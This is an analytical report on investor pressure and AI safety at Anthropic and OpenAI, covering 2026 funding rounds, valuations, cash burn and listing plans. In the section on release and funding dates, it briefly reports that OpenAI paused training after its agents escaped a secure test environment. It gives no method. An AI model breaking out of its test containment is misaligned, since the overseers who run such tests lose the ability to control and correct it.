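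The clearest example of a safety choice that could cost a lab revenue is Anthropic's refusal, in an early 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, to let the government use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the models. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. In May, investors still paid more than twice February's price for its shares. They were evidently willing to let Anthropic turn down some business, though it was growing so fast that a few lost contracts would have mattered little to them.

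Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further than the prospectus. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead to follow its mission. He also proposes a law with speed limits that would prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and says Anthropic has begun taking steps to follow that framework voluntarily. By then Anthropic had also started working with embedded evaluators. These steps weaken Mowshowitz's conclusion somewhat, although taking steps towards a framework is a much smaller commitment than slowing down unilaterally.

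Amodei also says he does not want Anthropic to fall far behind. He believes a successful, careful lab pushes others to copy its safety practices, partly because talented people choose to work there. The push is stronger if the lab is in the lead, but he accepts that leading also speeds up the field. Investors can therefore fund Anthropic's growth and say they are supporting safety, and it is difficult to tell which they are paying for.

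### What investors have asked for

Some investors have strong public views about speed. Marc Andreessen, whose firm a16z bought OpenAI shares in March 2026, wrote in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". SoftBank's Masayoshi Son told shareholders in 2024 that he believed he was born to bring about artificial superintelligence. By contrast, Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, signed a March 2023 open letter asking labs to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Anthropic did not pause, and Amodei now writes that a pause made little sense then because researchers could not have learned much about safety from models that weak.

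None of these investors was publicly asking a lab to speed up or delay the release of a particular model, and no large investor in OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have done so. But Tallinn's case shows that an early investor could want slower development and fail to get it.

Advisers to ordinary investors tend to treat safety as a cost to watch. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to look for signs that stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. It also warns that a safety failure could lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation and the loss of business customers. A shareholder who followed this advice would worry about both too much caution and too little.

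Shareholders in large technology companies have mostly used formal proposals about AI to request information. In December 2023, about a fifth of the votes at Microsoft backed a proposal for a report on AI and misinformation. Two months later, more than a third of the votes at Apple backed one for a report on how the company used AI and what ethical rules it followed. Neither proposal called for the company to slow down. Norway's sovereign wealth fund supported the Apple proposal, which fits the argument that long-term, diversified owners want companies to be more careful.

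OpenAI has no public shareholders who could make such a proposal. At Anthropic, people who bought shares at the listing would have to wait until at least November 2027 to make one, because rules the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2020 require a proposer to have held shares for a year. The founders, who hold a majority of votes, could then defeat the proposal.

### Release dates and funding dates

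Critics often rely on timing because they have no direct requests from investors to examine. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that Anthropic loosened its safety promises as its valuation rose. On 24 February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion, the company removed a commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. It replaced the commitment with goals it called ambitious but nonbinding, regular risk reports, and some recommendations for the whole industry.

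The timing suggests investor influence, but Anthropic had already announced the $30 billion round on 12 February. Investors who wanted the change would more likely have asked for it before they paid, though they may have known it was coming. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a different reason, saying that stopping alone would not help while competitors carried on. The company took the same position in its prospectus eight months later.

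Events in June point the other way. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had just raised $65 billion and confidentially filed to list its shares when it wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Timing alone would suggest that money made Anthropic more willing to pause in June, after making it less willing in February. The June statement was also conditional on other developers around the world agreeing and on some way to enforce the agreement. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long called such warnings "doom marketing", a way to make the company's products sound more powerful.

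Release dates are also hard to interpret. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding security flaws. Investors still joined Anthropic's large funding round the following month, so they evidently did not need a general release to reward progress. The limited release may even have convinced them that Anthropic was ahead.

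New models now appear so often that a funding announcement will usually fall close to a release by chance. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on at least four dates between 1 September and 26 October 2026, and about two thirds of the days in that period fell within a week of one of those releases. Showing that funding affects the schedule would require knowing when a model was ready and whether the lab then hurried or delayed its release, and the labs do not publish that information.

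Fortune reported on September 26 that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, after its agents again escaped a secure test environment. OpenAI was still relying on private investors and raised another round that autumn, so its need for money did not prevent the pause. The pause also did not delay OpenAI's next product, GPT-6.1 Sol, which was released three days later.

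## What happens to a lab when investors hold back?

In September 2026, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By early December it had collected about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and was still seeking more.

### How the round shrank

In mid-September, investors offered to buy shares at a valuation of $1.2 trillion. OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, partly because demand for its coding tool, Codex, was growing, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). Too few investors accepted the terms it then proposed. In October it reportedly lowered its price by $150 billion, according to *OpenAI Cuts $150 Billion Valuation as Anthropic Reports $80 Billion Loss* (Ishtiaque, 2026). By the end of the month it was seeking to raise no more than $20 billion. The new price was slightly above the investors'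 first offer and 47% above the $852 billion valuation in its March round. Investors still thought the company had become much more valuable since the spring.

HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that some investors cut their allocations when OpenAI set a deadline at the end of October. Investors from the United Arab Emirates led the round with the American firm Coatue. MGX was probably one of them, since it has bought OpenAI shares many times. A lab depends more on its most willing investors when others hold back, which could give an Emirati fund some of the soft power that Dario Amodei worried about. But even the whole $11 billion was small compared with the cash OpenAI already had.

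OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, called the round unplanned and opportunistic. She said it began when investors got in touch after a publication wrongly reported that OpenAI was raising money, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI bosses shrug off Anthropic's IPO*. Her account fits the September reports that investors made the first approach, but fits the later stages less well. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, cites a Financial Times report from 1 December in which a financial adviser described "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. None of that adviser's wealthy clients had shown any interest.

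*OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that investors disliked how little they could learn about OpenAI's finances and worried about how fast it was using cash. In September, OpenAI had told them that its annualised revenue (roughly its latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than the figure it had given a month earlier. AI shares were also falling, but Anthropic sold more than $100 billion of stock in the same market, so doubts about OpenAI itself probably mattered more than the general mood.

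### Three disputed figures

Investors wired $11 billion to OpenAI on 6 November, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Six days later CNBC put the total at $15 billion, according to *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). But the Financial Times still put it at about $11 billion on 1 December. CNBC may have counted another $4 billion that investors had promised but not paid, so the lower figure is the safer estimate of cash received.

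Reports also disagree about whether the $1.25 trillion includes the new money. The Financial Times says it does, while 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, summarising The Information, says it does not. Friar said the valuation was almost one and a half times March's, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026), but that fits both accounts if she meant March's $852 billion. Either way, $20 billion would buy about 1.6% of OpenAI.

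The $64.6 billion that SoftBank has invested in OpenAI covers only earlier rounds. The reports on the autumn round do not name SoftBank as a buyer, and the cost of any shares it did buy would be in addition to that figure.

### Why the listing moved to 2027

OpenAI filed confidentially to list its shares in June 2026. The same month, Bloomberg reported that it might wait until 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly rejected an earlier listing at a lower valuation and was holding out for $1 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public". OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

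OpenAI had reasons besides price to delay its listing, since private investors were offering a $1.2 trillion valuation within days of Altman's decision. In November he said there were "real downsides to being public" while the industry was volatile and faced big decisions about safety. OpenAI could also afford to wait. A person familiar with the September talks told Bloomberg that new private money could push the listing back by one or two quarters. A prospectus published that autumn would also have let investors compare OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's much smaller ones, just after OpenAI had corrected its revenue figure.

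The delay hurts SoftBank most. Its shares fell by as much as 13% when the news broke in June, and it has to keep paying interest on its loans while it waits. Existing shareholders usually have to wait about six months after a listing before they can sell. If OpenAI listed in June 2027, SoftBank could start selling around the end of that year, nine months before its $11.87 billion bank loan falls due. If the listing slipped by another year, SoftBank would have to repay or replace the loan before it could sell.

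Shares in Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley also slipped in June, probably because a later listing delays their fees. OpenAI's employees have to wait longer to sell their shares on the open market. A sovereign fund that bought with its own money can wait more easily because it has no lender to repay.

### How long OpenAI's money would last

OpenAI expects to use $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). In February, OpenAI forecast $25 billion for 2026. Its revenue is on course to beat an earlier forecast by about $5 billion, or 16%, so its spending must be roughly $25 billion above plan. 杨 attributes the outflow mainly to computing contracts and hardware, including a custom chip called Jalapeno and a consumer device.

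OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September. Nvidia's last $10 billion arrived around then, and the estimate below assumes the September figure includes it. SoftBank paid its last $10 billion in October, and the autumn investors added $11 billion in November. No large commitments from the March round remain unpaid.

OpenAI used $3.7 billion in the first quarter, which leaves $41.3 billion for the other three. The table's fourth-quarter figure is an assumed $15 billion, slightly more than the average for those three quarters, because OpenAI's spending was accelerating.

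| Billions of dollars | Without the rest of the round | With another $9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the end of September 2026 | 100 | 100 |
| Received in October and November | 21 | 21 |
| Rest of the autumn round | 0 | 9 |
| Cash used from October to December | −15 | −15 |
| Cash at the end of 2026 | 106 | 115 |
| Cash runs out if OpenAI uses $40 billion every year | August 2029 | November 2029 |
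| Cash runs out if it uses $40 billion in 2027 and $64 billion a year afterwards | January 2029 | End of February 2029 |
| Cash runs out if it uses $72 billion every year | June 2028 | August 2028 |

The $64 billion is the annual average for 2028 to 2030, based on a July presentation to investors which forecast that OpenAI would use $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. Subtracting the latest figures for 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion for the last three years. The $72 billion figure applies if OpenAI exceeds its 2027 forecast by 80%, as it exceeded its 2026 forecast.

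The missing $9 billion would therefore fund OpenAI for only another six weeks to three months. Failing to raise it would do little direct damage, but it suggests that a much larger round would be difficult at this price. OpenAI cannot safely run out of cash, so it would have to raise new money well before the dates in the table, in the worst case by about the end of 2027. That would make a second postponement of the listing more dangerous than the first.

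These forecasts depend heavily on sales. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI told investors in February it would spend about $600 billion on computing, then raised the figure to $856 billion in July. Yet its forecast of total cash use improved, which is possible only if it expected to earn much more or spend much less on other things.

OpenAI forecasts revenue of about $105 billion for 2027, three times the 2026 figure. It would reach that if revenue grew by 30% every quarter, about the rate it expects for the fourth quarter of 2026. At 20% a quarter, revenue would be about $84 billion. The $21 billion shortfall would be larger than the autumn round, although OpenAI would need somewhat less computing because it would serve fewer customers.

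### What OpenAI could change

So far, OpenAI has kept up its spending despite investors' doubts. Its cash use rose sharply in the same months that its funding round shrank, because it could draw on the money it had raised in March. If investors kept holding back, it could make its money last in several ways.

OpenAI could save the most on its computing contracts, which it estimated earlier in 2026 would cost about $750 billion up to 2030. Postponing a tenth of that would defer $75 billion in spending, more than eight times what it is still trying to raise. Suppliers would have to agree. Amazon and Microsoft have a reason to, because they own OpenAI shares and would lose on both the shares and the contracts if it failed. Oracle, its largest supplier, has no such stake. OpenAI could also slow down its Ohio campus fairly cheaply, since it owes no rent on unfinished buildings.

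OpenAI could postpone its chip and consumer device, or buy fewer companies. Cutting back on training would save more, but customers can switch to Claude or Gemini within days if those models pull ahead. Raising prices could also drive customers away. A 10% increase would add about $10 billion to 2027's forecast revenue if no customers left, but OpenAI spent the autumn cutting prices to win customers.

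According to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026), OpenAI can borrow, but borrowing is expensive because the company has no credit rating from the major agencies. At 9%, the rate Anthropic pays on its notes to Broadcom, borrowing the missing $9 billion would cost about $810 million a year in interest, which OpenAI could easily afford in 2027. Borrowing enough to cover a whole year's losses would be much riskier, because OpenAI would have to pay interest while still burning cash.

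### A lower price

OpenAI could also sell shares at a lower price than in its last round, which investors call a "down round". *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) argues that OpenAI is in a "down-round trap" because it could not list anywhere near $1.25 trillion, and a lower price would bring in less money and damage its reputation with investors. Two investors also told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below that price unless the mood improved quickly.

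Anthropic's share price provides a rough check on OpenAI's valuation. At its listing, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion, or about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The same multiple would value OpenAI at about $880 billion, 30% below its autumn price but slightly above its March price. On 1 December, Anthropic's shares passed $110, a third above the listing price. At that level, the same comparison would value OpenAI at about $1.17 trillion.

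OpenAI has heavier losses than Anthropic, which justifies a lower multiple, so Pejic is probably right that OpenAI would have to accept less than $1.25 trillion. But the size of the discount depends on a share price that rose by a third in a week.

A lower price would do little harm to OpenAI itself. Raising $20 billion at $880 billion would mean selling about 2.3% of the company instead of 1.6%. It would mainly hurt existing shareholders, including employees and the investors who paid the autumn price. SoftBank might also have to give its banks more cash under its August loan. These shareholders have good reason to prefer a smaller round, or none, to one at a lower price.

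### Anthropic's much larger cushion

Anthropic's investors held back too, but only on price. They had expected the company to list at $2 trillion, and it had to settle for $1.5 trillion. It still raised far more than OpenAI:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.567 billion |
| Cash at the end of September | More than $100 billion | $132 billion, including short-term investments |
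| Raised from October to early December | $21 billion | About $117 billion after costs |
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion | $1.5 trillion at listing |

The OpenAI figures come from press reports and the Anthropic figures mostly from filings. Pejic puts Anthropic's proceeds at $107 billion, which matches the basic share offering plus the $26 billion private sale. The total after costs is higher than Pejic's because it includes about $12 billion from another 147 million shares, sold under an option that the banks running a listing normally receive.

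OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, although the two companies' accounts may not be fully comparable. Anthropic's operations brought in more cash than they used. If Anthropic began using $40 billion a year, as OpenAI expects to, its $249 billion would last about six years.

An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another". OpenAI's valuation was 17% below Anthropic's on the figures above. Pejic attributes the gap in their finances to OpenAI's early focus on consumers, many of whom pay nothing. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on access to models through software, nearly double OpenAI's share. OpenAI's business sales have since grown quickly and now make up most of its revenue, so the gap could narrow.

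### Do public shareholders make a lab more independent?

A private lab that asks too high a price for its shares may find no buyers, as OpenAI did for about half of its round. A listed lab can almost always sell some shares, but it has to accept the market price. Anthropic therefore no longer needs to persuade GIC, MGX or Amazon to join another round. Its published accounts should also help it borrow, since investors complain that they cannot see enough of OpenAI's finances.

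Public shareholders also have little say in how Anthropic is run, and some did not choose to invest. Anthropic's shares rose from about $82 to more than $110 in the last week of November, partly because it joined a major stock index and funds that track the index had to buy its shares. These funds cannot threaten to sell over a delayed release.

But the market reacts to bad news every day. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading, during a sell-off in which Nvidia lost about 14%. According to *Anthropic's $83 IPO* (Singh, 2026), anyone who had bought at the first day's opening price was already down by a fifth. The banks had also just exercised in full their option on the 147 million extra shares. Otherwise, they could have supported the price by buying shares on the market to cover those sales.

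Such swings do not take cash from Anthropic, but its staff own shares and can compare their value with a rival's offer. The market may also reward striking capabilities before anyone has had time to judge them. Pejic attributes part of the late-November rise to news that Anthropic's models might have broken some encryption standards. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack does not break the American standards.

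Listing has therefore made Anthropic less dependent on a few funds but exposed it to public investors, who are less patient. It has enough cash to ignore their demands for several years. OpenAI would have less freedom if it listed in 2027, because it might soon have to sell more shares at whatever price investors offered.

### Could the losses spread?

Central banks worry more about lenders' losses than shareholders', because banks that lose heavily may stop lending to everyone else. In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that AI companies' shares looked especially expensive. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* that December cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the companies' own cash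 flows, mostly as debt. It warned that, with this much borrowing, a fall in AI shares could also cause losses on loans.

Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), told Reuters in October 2025 that the AI boom might end like the dot-com boom of the 1990s but was unlikely to cause a financial crisis. The biggest spenders were profitable technology companies using their own cash, so a crash would mainly hurt shareholders. But the IMF estimated in its January 2026 *World Economic Outlook Update* that a moderate fall in AI shares, combined with tighter credit, could reduce global growth by 0.4 percentage points.

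Gourinchas's argument has weakened since he made it, because debt now finances more of the AI boom. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, reported in *Financing the AI boom: from cash flows to debt* (2026) that private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, had lent more than $200 billion to AI-related companies. Amazon, one of the profitable spenders, now uses more cash than it brings in, and SoftBank has borrowed heavily from banks and bondholders.

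If OpenAI failed, its shareholders would bear most of the first losses, because the company has little ordinary debt. SoftBank's lenders would be fairly well protected unless Arm's shares also collapsed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could lose a large customer and remain profitable.

Oracle is more worrying because it has borrowed heavily to build data centres and earns much less than the largest technology companies. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe its lenders.
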